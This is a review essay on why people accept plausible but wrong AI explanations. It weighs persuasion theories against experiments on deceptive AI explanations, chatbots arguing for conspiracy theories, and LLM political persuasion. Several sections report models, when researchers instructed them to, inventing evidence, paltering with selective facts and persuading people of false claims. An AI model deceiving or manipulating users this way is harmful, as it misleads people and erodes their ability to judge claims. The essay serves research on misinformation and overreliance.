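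Deceptive explanations moved people's ratings of both true and false headlines about 0.25 points further in the wrong direction than deceptive labels alone. (Danry and colleagues report coefficients of 0.32 and −0.72, but these are interaction terms, which compare one difference with another.) The shift was enough to make people rate false headlines above true ones. With deceptive labels alone, they had still rated true headlines slightly higher, at 2.61 against 2.39.

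The explanations added to the effect of the labels, but the labels had the larger effect. Without an explanation, changing a label from honest to deceptive raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.01. A label contains no reasons, so these shifts seem to reflect trust in the source.

Explanations also strengthened deceptive verdicts more than honest ones. If people had treated an explanation only as a sign of competence, as in Liao and Sundar's explainability heuristic, it should have strengthened both about equally. But part of the difference may come from the scale, because people who rate a false headline at 1.68 have little room to rate it lower.

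Danry and colleagues also report that people changed their ratings more after deceptive explanations than after honest ones, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. This is weaker evidence that deceptive explanations make better arguments, because a person who already doubts a false headline has little to revise when an honest explanation agrees with her.

The trivia results support this view less. A deceptive label raised belief in false trivia by 1.19 points, and adding an explanation did not raise it further. Danry and colleagues suggest that people need less convincing when little is at stake, and that news headlines matter more to them. The sufficiency principle would give the same account, since a label alone could make people as confident as they wanted to be about a piece of trivia. But Danry and colleagues proposed this after seeing the results, and they had not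 varied the stakes.

### Valid and invalid explanations

The main results show that reasons can add to the effect of a label. To show that people weigh those reasons, researchers also need evidence that worse reasons persuade less. Danry and colleagues therefore classified each explanation as logically valid or invalid. An explanation was valid if the label would have to be true whenever the explanation was true, so a false explanation could still be valid.

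For false headlines, invalid deceptive explanations led to lower belief than valid ones, by about 0.23 points (2.35 versus 2.58). That is about the same as with a bare deceptive label (2.39), as if people had given the invalid explanations no weight. Invalidity weakened deceptive explanations more than honest ones, with a coefficient of −0.35 (p = 0.02). The preprint's text describes this result as an increase in belief, which contradicts the minus sign, but the published version corrects it to lower belief. For true headlines, the effect of validity was not significant.

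This is the best evidence in the study that people respond to the quality of the reasoning, but it is fragile. The stimulus list contains only 11 false headlines, each with a single deceptive explanation. Four of these explanations were valid and seven were invalid, so validity varied with the headline. One valid explanation supported a claim that Elon Musk had offered to buy Facebook and delete it, while an invalid one supported a claim that Dick Cheney had been hanged at Guantanamo Bay. People may have found the Cheney headline harder to believe regardless of the explanation.

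The published table for this analysis also lists 11,780 ratings, which is every headline rating in the study, although the text describes an analysis limited to people who saw explanations. If the table is right, some of the effect must come from people who saw no explanation and so could not have known whether it was valid.

The type of flaw matters too. One false headline claimed that the Biden administration had begged Trump for nuclear codes. The deceptive explanation quoted the Trump campaign as saying that Biden was hiding from his record, which is almost irrelevant to the claim. By contrast, the valid explanation for the Facebook headline mostly repeated it. A reader can notice that a reason is irrelevant without being able to follow an inference. These explanations are unlike the four steps about the screening test, which are relevant throughout and fail only at the end. Recent models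 rarely write explanations as disconnected from the claim as the worst of GPT-3's, so their readers will less often have this easy warning.

A further analysis in the preprint fits the view that content matters. It used GPT-4 to estimate how strongly the public would think each claim in an explanation supported the label. Belief in false headlines rose with this estimate, but showed no reliable relation to the explanation's length, its reading ease, or how believable its claims were on their own. For true headlines, longer deceptive explanations were less effective, the opposite of what would happen if people took length as a sign of strength. Deceptive explanations that were easy to read were slightly more effective. This was a post-hoc analysis of the same small set of explanations, so it has the same weakness as the result on validity.

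### Reflection and trust

Danry and colleagues gave participants three items from an extended cognitive reflection test, which measures how well people resist a tempting first answer. Scores made no significant difference to the effect of deceptive verdicts, with or without explanations. If people accepted deceptive explanations because they did not stop to think, higher scorers should have resisted them better.

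The null result is unsurprising if flawed arguments convince people, because someone can resist her first impulse, consider a false claim about the news and still have no way of knowing that it is false. But the result fits the opposing view equally well, because, as Danry and colleagues themselves suggest, reflective people may also leave the judgment to an AI system that seems to be checking facts. The three-item test is also a coarse measure, and it captures a general tendency to reflect rather than how hard anyone thought about a particular headline.

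People who trusted the AI system more were more easily misled by labels that came without an explanation. For false headlines, each additional standard deviation of trust added 0.35 points to the effect of a deceptive label. Adding an explanation changed this figure by only −0.01, which was not statistically significant.

The extra persuasion from explanations therefore did not come mainly from people who trusted the system. If explanations worked by making a trusted machine look even more capable, trusting people should probably have responded to them most. But this does not mean that explanations replaced trust. Trust predicted acceptance about as strongly with explanations as without them, which would not have happened if people had judged only the reasons. These results fit the heuristic-systematic model best, because it allows the effects of cues and arguments to add together.

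The estimate is also imprecise enough that the true change could be nearly 0.2 points in either direction. Participants answered the trust questions after seeing all the verdicts, so some may have come to trust the system because it had convinced them.

After reading a deceptive explanation, people who said they knew more about a headline's topic believed false headlines more. Danry and colleagues think overconfidence may be the reason. But people rated their knowledge after reading the explanation, and the explanation may have made them feel better informed.

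### Arguing for conspiracy theories

Danry's participants read only a sentence or two, whereas in a conversation a model can build a case and answer objections. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) report four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it between 25 and 75 on a 100-point scale. A language model then argued for or against the theory. According to the researchers' fact-checks, about nine in ten of the theories were false.

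The first three experiments used versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers allowed it to invent evidence in the first two and instructed it to use only accurate and truthful arguments in the third. The table gives the average change in belief and, among claims for the theories, the share that the fact-checking system rated false.

| Version of GPT-4o | Change when arguing for | Change when arguing against | False claims when arguing for |
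|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard, accurate claims only | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

When the model could lie, it was about as good at spreading a theory as at countering one. In the first two experiments, people even rated its arguments for the theories stronger than those against them. The truth did have one advantage in the first experiment, where 16% of people who heard arguments against a theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for one.

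Restricting the model to accurate claims made it about two-thirds less effective at spreading a theory and had no detectable effect on how well it countered one. Part of the reduction occurred because, in about 15% of the conversations where the restricted model was told to argue for a theory, it did not do so and often ended up arguing against it. When it did argue for the theory, it had 64% of the standard version's effect.

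Source and style do not easily explain the remaining loss. In both experiments, people talked to GPT-4o, and it wrote roughly 1,250 words per conversation. The main planned difference was in what it could say. GPT-4o may also have become more hesitant, and the two experiments recruited their participants separately, so the comparison is less secure than one within a single experiment. But it suggests that people responded to the content.

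This can happen even if they haven't spotted any lies. If it were real, an invented document proving a cover-up would be better evidence for the cover-up than anything the model can honestly cite. A reader who believes invented and honest claims equally, and considers only what they imply, will find the invented case more convincing. Costello and colleagues conclude that AI persuasion works through "facts" that people cannot check during a conversation.

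Accurate claims can also mislead. In each of the first three experiments, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate arguments still increased belief, by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points on average. The model could pick out suggestive facts, omit their context and combine them to imply something false, which Costello and colleagues call paltering. The chatbot's argument about the screening test is similar because it leaves out how rare the disease is, though it isn't intended to mislead.

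In the fourth experiment, three newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, increased belief in the theories by between 16 and 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories even when the researchers told it to promote them, and belief fell by 14 points. Across all four experiments, people who trusted AI more moved further in whichever direction the model argued, so the source mattered even in long arguments full of evidence.

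### The number of factual claims

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., 2025) reports a much larger test of whether people respond to evidence or to manner. In the study, 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. The researchers instructed the models to use one of eight strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values or presenting facts and evidence.

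The instruction to present facts worked best, shifting opinion by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction only to be as persuasive as possible. Moral appeals worked less well than that basic instruction, and tailoring the argument to the individual added less than a point. Conversations with more factual claims were generally more persuasive. Across the eight strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the number of claims accounts for 44% of the variation in persuasion across all their conditions.

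Greater persuasiveness tended to come with lower accuracy. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to present facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. In the combination of settings the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, models made about 22 claims per conversation, and nearly 30% of them were inaccurate. Across all conditions, models averaged under six claims per conversation, with 16% inaccurate.

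The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across conditions, inaccurate claims also gave no extra advantage once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. Models that quickly produced a lot of evidence also made more errors, and people did not discount the errors.

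In these experiments, the models were trying to change people's political opinions. An ordinary chatbot that gets a medical probability wrong is not usually trying to persuade the user. The experiments show how effective a large amount of evidence can be when a model is trying to persuade, but they probably overstate how much evidence people encounter in everyday answers.

One objection to reading these results as evidence for the central route is that the number of claims may itself be a cue, much like length. Petty and colleagues argued the same about the number of arguments in Chaiken's experiments.

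The finding about inaccurate claims does not answer the objection. Accuracy would make no difference to someone who only noticed the number of claims, or to someone who weighed each claim but could not check it during a nine-minute conversation.

The conspiracy experiments are a better test of whether people respond only to the number of claims. In the first three, conversations averaged 12.9, 12.6 and 12.0 concrete, checkable claims, while the effect of arguing for a theory was 13.6, 11.9 and 4.6 points. If only the number of claims mattered, the effect should have stayed about the same. However, the averages combine arguments for and against the theories, and in the third experiment some claims in the "for" conversations counted against the theory. The number of claims is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, but it may explain part of it.

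A fairer test would keep the number of claims constant and vary their relevance. One model might give 20 relevant facts about a housing policy, while another might give five of those facts and 15 accurate but irrelevant ones about the history of the ministry. If both were equally persuasive, the number of facts would be the likely cause. If the first were much more persuasive, people would have to be considering what the facts implied.

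### Whether the beliefs last

Petty and Cacioppo predict that attitudes formed by the central route are more durable, which provides another way to test this view. If flawed arguments convince users by that route, the users' mistaken beliefs should last, resist correction and affect their behaviour.

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again a month after their conversations with GPT-4o and found that between 36% and 42% of the original effect on their political opinions remained. An effect lasting that long after a few minutes of conversation would be surprising if all the participants had merely deferred to the model. But more than half of the effect had gone, and the study had no comparison group whose opinions rested on cues alone. If such opinions also kept 40% of their strength after a month, the result would not show whether arguments or cues had persuaded the participants.

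The evidence seems to go against the prediction about resistance to correction. If the model had tried to increase participants' belief in a theory, Costello and colleagues told them afterwards that it might have used false information, and a second model rebutted each false claim. Belief then fell by 19.2 points in the first experiment, ending 5.8 points below its original level, and by 15.4 points in the second, ending 3.2 points below.

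This setting was unusually favourable for a correction, which came immediately, answered the claims the person had just read, and revealed that the source had lied. A counterargument made months later by someone who knew about neither the claims nor the lie would be a harder test. Quick reversal is also compatible with having thought about the arguments. A person who believes a theory because of a document has good reason to drop the theory on learning that the document was invented. A person who simply trusted the model would also drop the theory on learning that the model had lied, so researchers cannot use the reversal to tell the two apart.

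The fourth experiment comes closer to doing so. The researchers also gave a corrective conversation to people whom the first model had argued out of a theory, and those people kept their new view. If corrections worked by discrediting everything the first model had said, this group should have drifted back towards the theory. People seem to have distinguished claims that had been refuted from claims that hadn't. But the second model may have argued against the theory in both groups, in which case people could have been agreeing with whichever model they talked to last.

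The same experiment partly tests the prediction about behaviour. Participants wrote a mock social media post about the theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. Arguments from Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4 raised belief by more than 20 points, but for each model the share of people willing to post in favour of the theory rose by less than nine percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Arguments against a theory reduced that share by about 24 points on average. If the pro-theory arguments had produced firm convictions, more people would probably have acted on them. Costello and colleagues suggest instead that people are more cautious in public, where sharing something false can damage their reputation.

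### Learning from a wrong explanation

*Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence that people absorb the content of an explanation and keep using it. In its experiment, 160 people classified photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. They classified six buildings alone, then twelve more, and finally another six alone. For the middle twelve, one group had no help, while the others saw the AI system's answer by itself, with a correct explanation or with an incorrect one.

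The answer was always correct, and only the explanations varied. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to write incorrect explanations that pointed to features visible in the picture but matched them to the wrong style. For example, a building correctly labelled Art Deco might come with an explanation citing features of Georgian architecture.

Incorrect explanations impaired participants' performance on the final six buildings, when the AI system was no longer available. They also led to poorer answers when participants had to describe each style in their own words. The researchers call this a misinformation effect.

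Source and style alone do not easily explain the result. A participant who trusted the AI system and ignored its reasons would have learned as much from the correct labels as the people who saw only labels. To do worse afterwards, participants must have taken in something from the explanations. Incorrect explanations also lowered performance while the AI system was still giving the right answers, even though anyone who copied those answers would have scored 100%. At least some people must have rejected a correct answer because of the reasons attached to it.

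The usual measures of overreliance would miss this harm because accepting the AI system's answer was always the right decision. If a chatbot gives a student a correct answer with a bad explanation, the student may pass the homework but later fail the exam.

The experiment is less useful as a test of how long such errors last. The session took about 15 minutes, so participants saw the final buildings soon after the explanations. They had read accurate descriptions of the three styles at the start and could reopen them while they had the AI system's help. The errors occurred anyway, but participants may not have reopened the descriptions, and nobody told them that the explanations were wrong, so the result provides little evidence about whether such errors resist correction.

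The participants were also trying to learn, and they earned a bonus for each correct classification. Most knew little about architecture, so they had little basis for questioning what they read. People in that position can absorb a false fact about Art Deco without asking whether it justifies the label, much as eyewitnesses can absorb a misleading detail from a question. The experiment is strong evidence that people read and remembered the explanations, but weaker evidence that they assessed the reasoning before accepting it.

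## The view that cues change how the arguments are read

A reader usually knows which chatbot wrote an explanation before she reads it. If she trusts the chatbot, she may read its reasons more generously than she would read the same words from a stranger. On this view, the woman with the screening result does think about the four steps and reaches the 99% through her own thinking, but the hospital's name or the confident prose has made favourable thoughts more likely from the start.

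If a friend questioned the third step, she could defend it, which someone who had accepted the answer purely on trust could not do. But the same step might not have convinced her if it had come from a student's hobby project.

### Attenuation, additivity and bias

Both persuasion models allow cues to affect people who are thinking about the arguments. In the heuristic-systematic model, a rule such as "experts know best" takes so little effort that people can apply it while they examine what the expert says. Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe three ways heuristic and systematic processing can combine.

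In attenuation, a person who thinks carefully finds something that contradicts the cue, and the cue loses its influence. Suppose a well-known chatbot tells a traveller that a train leaving at 14:10 and taking 50 minutes will arrive at 15:10. If he does the sum himself, he gets 15:00, and the chatbot's reputation no longer affects whether he believes its answer.

In additivity, the cue and the arguments support the same conclusion, and each contributes to the person's judgement. If the chatbot had said 15:00, the traveller would have done the sum, agreed, and been slightly more confident than if he had only done the sum, because the chatbot is usually right.

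In bias, the cue leads the person to expect the arguments to be valid or invalid, and this expectation affects what she thinks as she reads them. The woman reads in the third step that her result is one of the 100, and wonders whether it matters that the disease is rare. If she is using the hospital's system, she may suppose that its developers have allowed for that, whereas with the hobby project she may suspect that the student forgot.

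A biasing cue and an additive cue can produce the same acceptance rate. The biasing cue changes a reader's opinion of the explanation's steps, while the additive cue raises her confidence in the answer without changing that opinion. Researchers therefore ask participants to write down their thoughts as well as their conclusions.

### The answering-machine experiment

In *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing*, Chaiken and Maheswaran (1994) found all three patterns in one experiment. Participants read a favourable description of a new telephone answering machine, the XT-100. Some believed they belonged to a small group whose opinions would carry a lot of weight, and that the machine would go on sale in their area. Others believed they belonged to a large group whose individual opinions were unimportant, and that the machine would go on sale elsewhere.

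The description came either from *Consumer Reports*, a magazine that tests products, or from a promotional pamphlet by the discount chain Kmart. Its arguments were strong, weak or an ambiguous mixture. Participants then rated the machine and listed their thoughts about the description.

| Importance of the task | Message | What determined attitudes | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Any | The source alone | None (heuristic processing only) |
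| High | Clear, and at odds with the source | The arguments alone | Attenuation |
| High | Clear, and in line with the source | The arguments and the source, separately | Additivity |
| High | Ambiguous | The source, partly by changing people's thoughts about the machine | Bias |

People who took the task seriously were persuaded by strong arguments from Kmart but not by weak ones from *Consumer Reports*. The source changed their thinking only when the arguments were mixed. In that case, they had more favourable thoughts about the machine if they believed the description came from *Consumer Reports*, although the words were the same.

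People may have listed thoughts that justified an opinion they had already formed. But the source also changed the opinions of participants with little at stake, without similarly affecting the thoughts they listed. If the thoughts were only justifications, these participants should have listed justifications too, unless they cared too little to bother.

*The role of mood and message ambiguity* (1994) reports a similar pattern among students whom the experimenters had put in a sad or happy mood. When the message was ambiguous, a highly credible source influenced the sad students' attitudes more than the happy students', and it biased the sad students' thoughts. This is weaker support because the study did not include a doubtful source for comparison.

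A cue may shape people's thoughts even without an ambiguous argument to interpret. Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe an experiment by Darke and colleagues in which students learned only that 80% of their fellow students supported comprehensive exams, or that 80% opposed them. Students whom the exams would affect came up with thoughts that favoured the majority's side, and those thoughts then influenced their attitudes. But these students were more persuaded by a poll of 1,000 students than by a poll of ten, whereas the size of the poll made no difference to students whom the exams would not affect. So motivated people seem to judge how reliable a cue is before it influences them. A motivated chatbot user might be swayed by a system with a long record of good answers but not by one that had impressed her only twice.

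### One source, several roles

Chaiken and Ledgerwood's model is closer to the elaboration likelihood model than they suggest. They say the elaboration likelihood model treats the two routes as mutually exclusive, but Petty and Briñol (2008), in *Psychological Processes Underlying Persuasion*, argue that any feature of a message or its source can affect attitudes in several ways, depending largely on how much the person is thinking. A source works as a simple cue only when the person is thinking little, but it can influence them in other ways when they are thinking hard.

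The source can affect how much the woman thinks if nothing else has already determined it. Petty and Briñol cite a finding by Priester and Petty that people examine a message more carefully when they doubt that its source is trustworthy. She might therefore work through the four steps if the chatbot has a reputation for mistakes, but skim them if she trusts it.

When people are thinking carefully, the source can itself be an argument if it bears on the merits of the case. Petty and Briñol give the example of an attractive person endorsing a beauty product, where the person's looks are some evidence that the product works. A chatbot's record on similar problems would be equivalent. If the woman knew that it had answered 95 of 100 screening questions correctly, she could reasonably count that in favour of the 99%. The source can also bias her thoughts, for which Petty and Briñol cite the answering-machine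 experiment.

Finally, the source can affect how much confidence people have in thoughts they have already had. *Elaboration and Validation Processes* (Briñol and Petty, 2015) describes an experiment in which people read strong or weak arguments for a new painkiller called Confrin. They learned only afterwards that the information came from a federal agency or from a 14-year-old's school report. The agency made people more favourable to the drug after strong arguments but less favourable after weak ones, because they had thought of objections to the weak arguments and now had more confidence in those objections. If the agency had acted as a cue or a source of bias, it should have helped the weak arguments too.

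This effect occurred only when people were thinking hard and learned the source after reading. Chatbot users nearly always know the source beforehand, so bias is the more likely effect for them. The exception would be when a colleague forwards a text and only later says it came from a chatbot.

The model gives a source so many possible roles that it can explain almost any source effect after the fact. It makes testable predictions only because it ties these roles to conditions that researchers can control, such as how much people are thinking and when they learn the source.

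### Auditors and an AI specialist

The most direct test with an AI source comes from accounting. In *Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists* (Commerford and Holman, 2022), 98 audit managers with an average of nearly seven years' experience were given the file of a fictional insurance company. The company's management had set aside $560 million for future claims, but a specialist at the audit firm put the figure at $588 million. They disagreed mainly about how much people would drive after the pandemic. Management expected travel to stay 16% below its historical level, and the specialist expected 10%. Each manager then proposed an adjustment to the company's figure, and a larger adjustment meant more reliance on the specialist.

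For half of the managers, the specialist was a group of human valuation experts, and for the other half it was the firm's own AI system. Half of each group received a memo that outlined the method and assumptions. The others received the same memo plus a list of specific reasons to expect more driving, such as low use of public transport and a 22% rise in sales of recreational vehicles. The specialist's estimate was the same for everyone. The table gives the average adjustments.

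| Memo | Human specialists | AI system | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | $19.20 million | $12.76 million | $6.44 million |
| Specific | $15.74 million | $16.66 million | −$0.92 million |

With the brief memo, the managers' adjustments were a third smaller when the estimate came from the AI system, the opposite of what the machine heuristic would predict. With the specific memo, the source made no reliable difference. Commerford and Holman conclude that the brief memo gave managers too little to think about, so they relied on the source, and that the specific memo let them judge the evidence. This is closest to attenuation in the heuristic-systematic model.

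The gap with the brief memo is statistically significant, but the evidence that the specific memo reduced it is modest (p = .05 on a one-sided test and about .09 on the usual two-sided test). The gap closed because reliance on the AI system rose by $3.9 million and reliance on the human specialists fell by $3.5 million, but neither change was significant at the 5% level. The planned test that Commerford and Holman treat as their main result gives no weight to the two specific-memo groups, so it mostly repeats the finding about the brief memo.

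Commerford and Holman also looked for signs that the specific memo had made managers think more. Managers who received it took longer, said they understood the specialist's process better, and used more words such as "how" and "what" when they justified their adjustments. All three differences were small and not significant, even on one-sided tests, and the specific memo was longer, so it would take more time to read anyway. The word count is especially doubtful evidence of more thought. To illustrate it, they quote a manager who proposed the full adjustment because the valuation group specialises in such estimates and knows what to expect. Petty and Cacioppo would class this as thought about the source rather than about how much people will drive.

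Managers who read the AI system's specific memo also agreed more with its assumptions, by 0.68 points on a seven-point scale, and each point of agreement was associated with an adjustment about $6.2 million larger. Together these figures account for roughly the whole $3.9 million rise. When the memo came from human specialists, the extra detail barely changed agreement. This fits the idea that the AI system's reasons persuaded managers, but they rated their agreement after choosing an adjustment and may have made their ratings match it.

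Commerford and Holman report a result only in a footnote that bears more directly on bias. Managers who read the specific memo rated its assumptions as much more subjective if they thought people had written it (5.63 on a seven-point scale) than if they thought the AI system had (4.29). The reasons were identical, so the source still affected how managers read the memo, even though it no longer affected their adjustments.

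The brief memo may also have produced bias. It gave the specialist's forecast with little support, so managers had to guess how good the reasoning behind it was, and they may have guessed more generously for human colleagues. Guessing this way would take some thought, and it would resemble what the students did when they supplied their own arguments for the majority's side.

The experiment suggests that experienced professionals use the source when an explanation gives them little other information. It does not show overreliance. Neither the specialist's estimate nor management's was the correct one, so a manager who discounted the AI system made no identifiable mistake. The managers also took part before ChatGPT appeared, and only 18% of them had used an AI system, so auditors today might first react to one differently.

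### Labels on sound and fallacious arguments

Testing for bias requires showing people both good and bad reasoning under different source labels. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 Americans to rate the logic of 32 comments on news stories. Half of the comments contained a fallacy. One commenter argued that fear of snakes had long saved lives in Nepal, so people should stick to the tradition. Each participant saw either the same label on every comment or no labels. The table shows the average ratings of the fallacious comments on a five-point scale.

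| Label | Rating of fallacious comments |
|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| No label | 2.40 |

Sound comments averaged 3.84, with little difference between the labels. People who believed a human had written the comments therefore rated good reasoning only about half a point higher than bad reasoning, compared with about 1.3 points higher among those who believed an AI system had written them.

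This result does not fit additivity, because a label that simply added credibility should also have raised the ratings of sound comments, and the scale left room for higher ratings. It does not fit attenuation either, because if people had found the flaws and given them more weight than the label, the label should have affected the ratings of fallacious comments least.

Bias fits better, provided that readers found the fallacies ambiguous. They probably did, since expert annotators often disagree about the comments in this collection. A reader who assumes that a thoughtful person wrote the comment about snakes may take it as a fair point about local experience. If she thinks a machine wrote it, she may notice that a long tradition proves very little.

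Nahar and colleagues favour another explanation, that a human label encouraged people to rely on a heuristic and think less. Participants who saw either of the two mainly human labels finished about three minutes sooner than the rest, or six seconds sooner per comment. Trust may have made them read less closely, which would explain why they missed flaws in the fallacious comments but judged the sound ones no less accurately. This matches Priester and Petty's finding that people scrutinise trusted sources less. But readers also finish a comment sooner when they see nothing wrong with it, so the time difference could be a result of the more generous ratings. Nahar and colleagues did not collect people's thoughts about each comment, which might have shown whether they thought less or thought in a biased way.

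Fallacious comments got almost the same rating with an AI label as with no label, so people were being lenient towards humans rather than especially hard on AI. Participants also said they trusted the human commenters more, at 3.69 on a five-point scale against 2.93 for AI. If trust causes the leniency, people should be more lenient towards AI wherever they trust it more than humans, as many seem to do with factual questions, but the experiment did not test this. Its participants were also reading online comments after an introduction to logical fallacies, not looking for an answer they needed.

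Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) found in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* that an AI label did not make messages about US policy proposals less persuasive. They gave people the messages with an AI label, a human label or no label, and measured their agreement with the proposals before and after. The AI label described the source as an expert model trained in US policy, so participants may have had little reason to trust it less. The experiment did not vary the strength of the arguments, so the result is compatible with attenuation, but also with people finding the two sources equally credible.

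### Plausible wrong answers as the ambiguous case

In the answering-machine experiment, the source biased careful readers when the arguments were neither clearly strong nor clearly weak. A plausible but wrong explanation is often ambiguous in the same way. Much of it is true, and the error may lie in an inference or an omission that a reader can interpret either way. If so, trust in a chatbot should influence even careful readers of its explanation by changing how they judge the reasons it gives.

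But whether an explanation is ambiguous depends on who is reading it. A statistician would see that the four steps leave out how rare the disease is. She would find the argument clearly weak, and the hospital's name should not make it more convincing. A reader who sees no problem has what persuasion researchers would call a strong argument, and her trust in the hospital can only add to her confidence. There is the most room for bias when a reader suspects that the rarity of the disease matters but cannot work out how, because her trust in the hospital could affect whether she pursues the doubt or drops it.

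Research on AI explanations has not yet clearly shown that cues change how people read the arguments. In the experiment by Danry and colleagues, trust in the AI system mattered about equally with and without explanations, so its effect seems to have been additive rather than a bias in how people read the explanations. But the explanations were short and sometimes plainly irrelevant, so they may have given participants little to interpret.

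The same bias could also help people accept right answers. The correct figure, 9%, sounds absurd for a test that is right 99% of the time. A woman who trusts the chatbot may work at the explanation until it makes sense, while one who distrusts it may take the strange number as proof of an error. Suppose careful readers with little trust would accept 60% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, and that trust raises both rates by 15 percentage points, to 75% and 65%. Overreliance would rise, but the gap would still be 10 points, so readers would be no worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

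## The view that two routes are the wrong division

The accounts so far differ on whether cues or arguments lead people to accept wrong answers, but in all of them cues and arguments are different kinds of influence. Some researchers doubt that this is the right distinction. One theory is that cues and arguments persuade in the same way. Another is that the important choice is whether to check an answer at all. A recent experiment suggests that many people barely read AI explanations, which is a more basic problem.

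### One kind of evidence

Kruglanski and Thompson's alternative in *Persuasion by a Single Route* (1999) is the unimodel, in which people draw conclusions from evidence, and a fact counts as evidence for someone only if she already believes an if-then rule that connects it to the conclusion. In one of their examples, an environmental specialist called Dr Smith argues for banning freon, a refrigerant, because it destroys the ozone layer. A listener who believes that anything harmful to the ozone layer should be banned can reach the conclusion by applying that rule to what Dr Smith says about freon, and one who believes that experts are right can reach it by applying that rule to Dr Smith's expertise.

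The woman with the screening result could also arrive at 99% in either way. She might believe that any answer from a leading system is right, or that if a test is right for 99% of people, a positive result is 99% likely to be right. The rule about tests is false, but she finds it natural, so the chatbot's four steps persuade her. In the unimodel, learning a better rule would protect her, but applying the same rule more carefully would not.

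Pieces of evidence differ in length, complexity, apparent relevance and position in the message. People need more motivation and mental capacity to use evidence that is long or hard to follow, but a cue can be longer and harder to follow than an argument. Kruglanski (2020), in *Appreciation and Override Processes in Attitude Change*, says the unimodel keeps the dual-process models' account of how much people think but rejects their division of persuasion into two kinds.

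Kruglanski and Thompson argue that earlier experiments had confounded the type of information with its difficulty. They reviewed 13 prominent studies behind the two models and found that the cue seemed easier to process than the arguments in all 13, and also came first in nine. In the final-exam experiment, for example, students heard a short statement about the source and then eight developed arguments. Students with little at stake may have relied on the statement about the source because it was brief and early, regardless of its type.

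To test this, Kruglanski and Thompson made the source information long. About 100 students at the University of Maryland read a one-page résumé of David Whittaker, who had worked either on university curricula or on physical education in elementary schools. They then read his letter in favour of comprehensive exams. In another experiment, 174 students read two one-sentence arguments followed by six longer ones, and the researchers varied the strength of each set separately. In each experiment, only some of the students expected that the exams could soon affect them.

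The table shows how much more the students favoured the exams, on a scale from −4 to 4, when the source was an expert or the arguments were strong.

| Evidence | Low personal relevance | High personal relevance |
|---|---|---|
| One-page résumé (expert minus non-expert) | −0.53 | +1.17 |
| Two brief arguments (strong minus weak) | +1.27 | +0.20 |
| Six longer arguments (strong minus weak) | +0.08 | +1.61 |

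The long résumé mattered only to students with something at stake, as arguments had in earlier experiments. The brief arguments mattered only to students with little at stake, as cues had. (The other three differences were not statistically significant.)

In two further experiments, all the students had something at stake, and some had to keep a nine-digit number in mind while they read. This distraction removed the expert's advantage when students read the full résumé, but not when they read a summary of about 50 words. Oddly, whenever distracted or uninvolved students read the full résumé, the physical-education specialist persuaded them somewhat more than the curriculum expert did. Most of these differences were not significant, but there should have been no consistent pattern if the students had failed to take in the résumé.

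### Replies from the two-route models

Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), in *The illusory second mode, or the cue is the message*, respond to 15 commentaries on their article, including ones from Petty's and Chaiken's groups. Defenders of the two models can resist the unimodel in several ways.

One defense of the two models is that the résumé biased how students read the letter. The letter combined two strong arguments with four fairly weak ones, which resembles the ambiguous message in the answering-machine experiment. Kruglanski and Thompson checked this against the thoughts that students had listed. Students' general thoughts about the exams and new arguments they had come up with themselves mediated the source's effect. Their thoughts about the letter's arguments did so only with the 50-word summary, as Chaiken and Maheswaran's account of bias would predict. A defender could also count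 the new arguments as biased thinking, since students were still thinking about the exams. Kruglanski and Thompson exclude them because researchers had usually measured bias only by thoughts about the arguments in the message.

Petty's side can also reply that the elaboration likelihood model never defined the routes by the type of information. In that model a source can serve as an argument, so involved students might have treated Whittaker's career as evidence about the exams, while uninvolved students might have examined two short arguments and then stopped. Kruglanski and Thompson answer that if the same information can be a cue or an argument, cues and arguments may differ only in which rule the person applies.

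The unimodel is harder to apply to influences that involve no obvious rule. Statements seem truer when their lettering is easy to read, but few people would say that legible statements tend to be true. Kruglanski and Thompson would have to assume that people apply such a rule without knowing it. The elaboration likelihood model can simply treat legibility as a cue.

The experiments are good evidence that earlier researchers mixed up the type of information with its difficulty. They are weaker evidence for a single process, because a flexible version of the elaboration likelihood model can explain most of the same results. Still, they change how the standard diagnostic can be interpreted. Motivated people may respond more to argument strength only because they are willing to use longer and harder information.

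### Style and content in AI text

The problem is especially relevant to chatbots, because many features of their answers are both style and content. Suppose the chatbot adds that a trial of 4,200 patients at three hospitals found the test to be 99% accurate, and cites the trial. This detail makes the answer longer and more authoritative in tone. If the trial is real, it also gives the woman a better reason to believe the accuracy figure. A researcher who removes the detail to make the answer plainer also removes some of the evidence.

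Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, group citations and structured responses with assertive phrasing and a confident tone as forms of "expert mimicry". They warn that users may mistake polish for reliability. This is a fair concern about citations that are invented or do not support the claim, but careful readers should want good citations.

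In the elaboration likelihood model, a citation is a cue or an argument depending on how the reader uses it. But it is hard to classify a reader who reads only the title of a cited trial and sees that the trial concerns the right disease.

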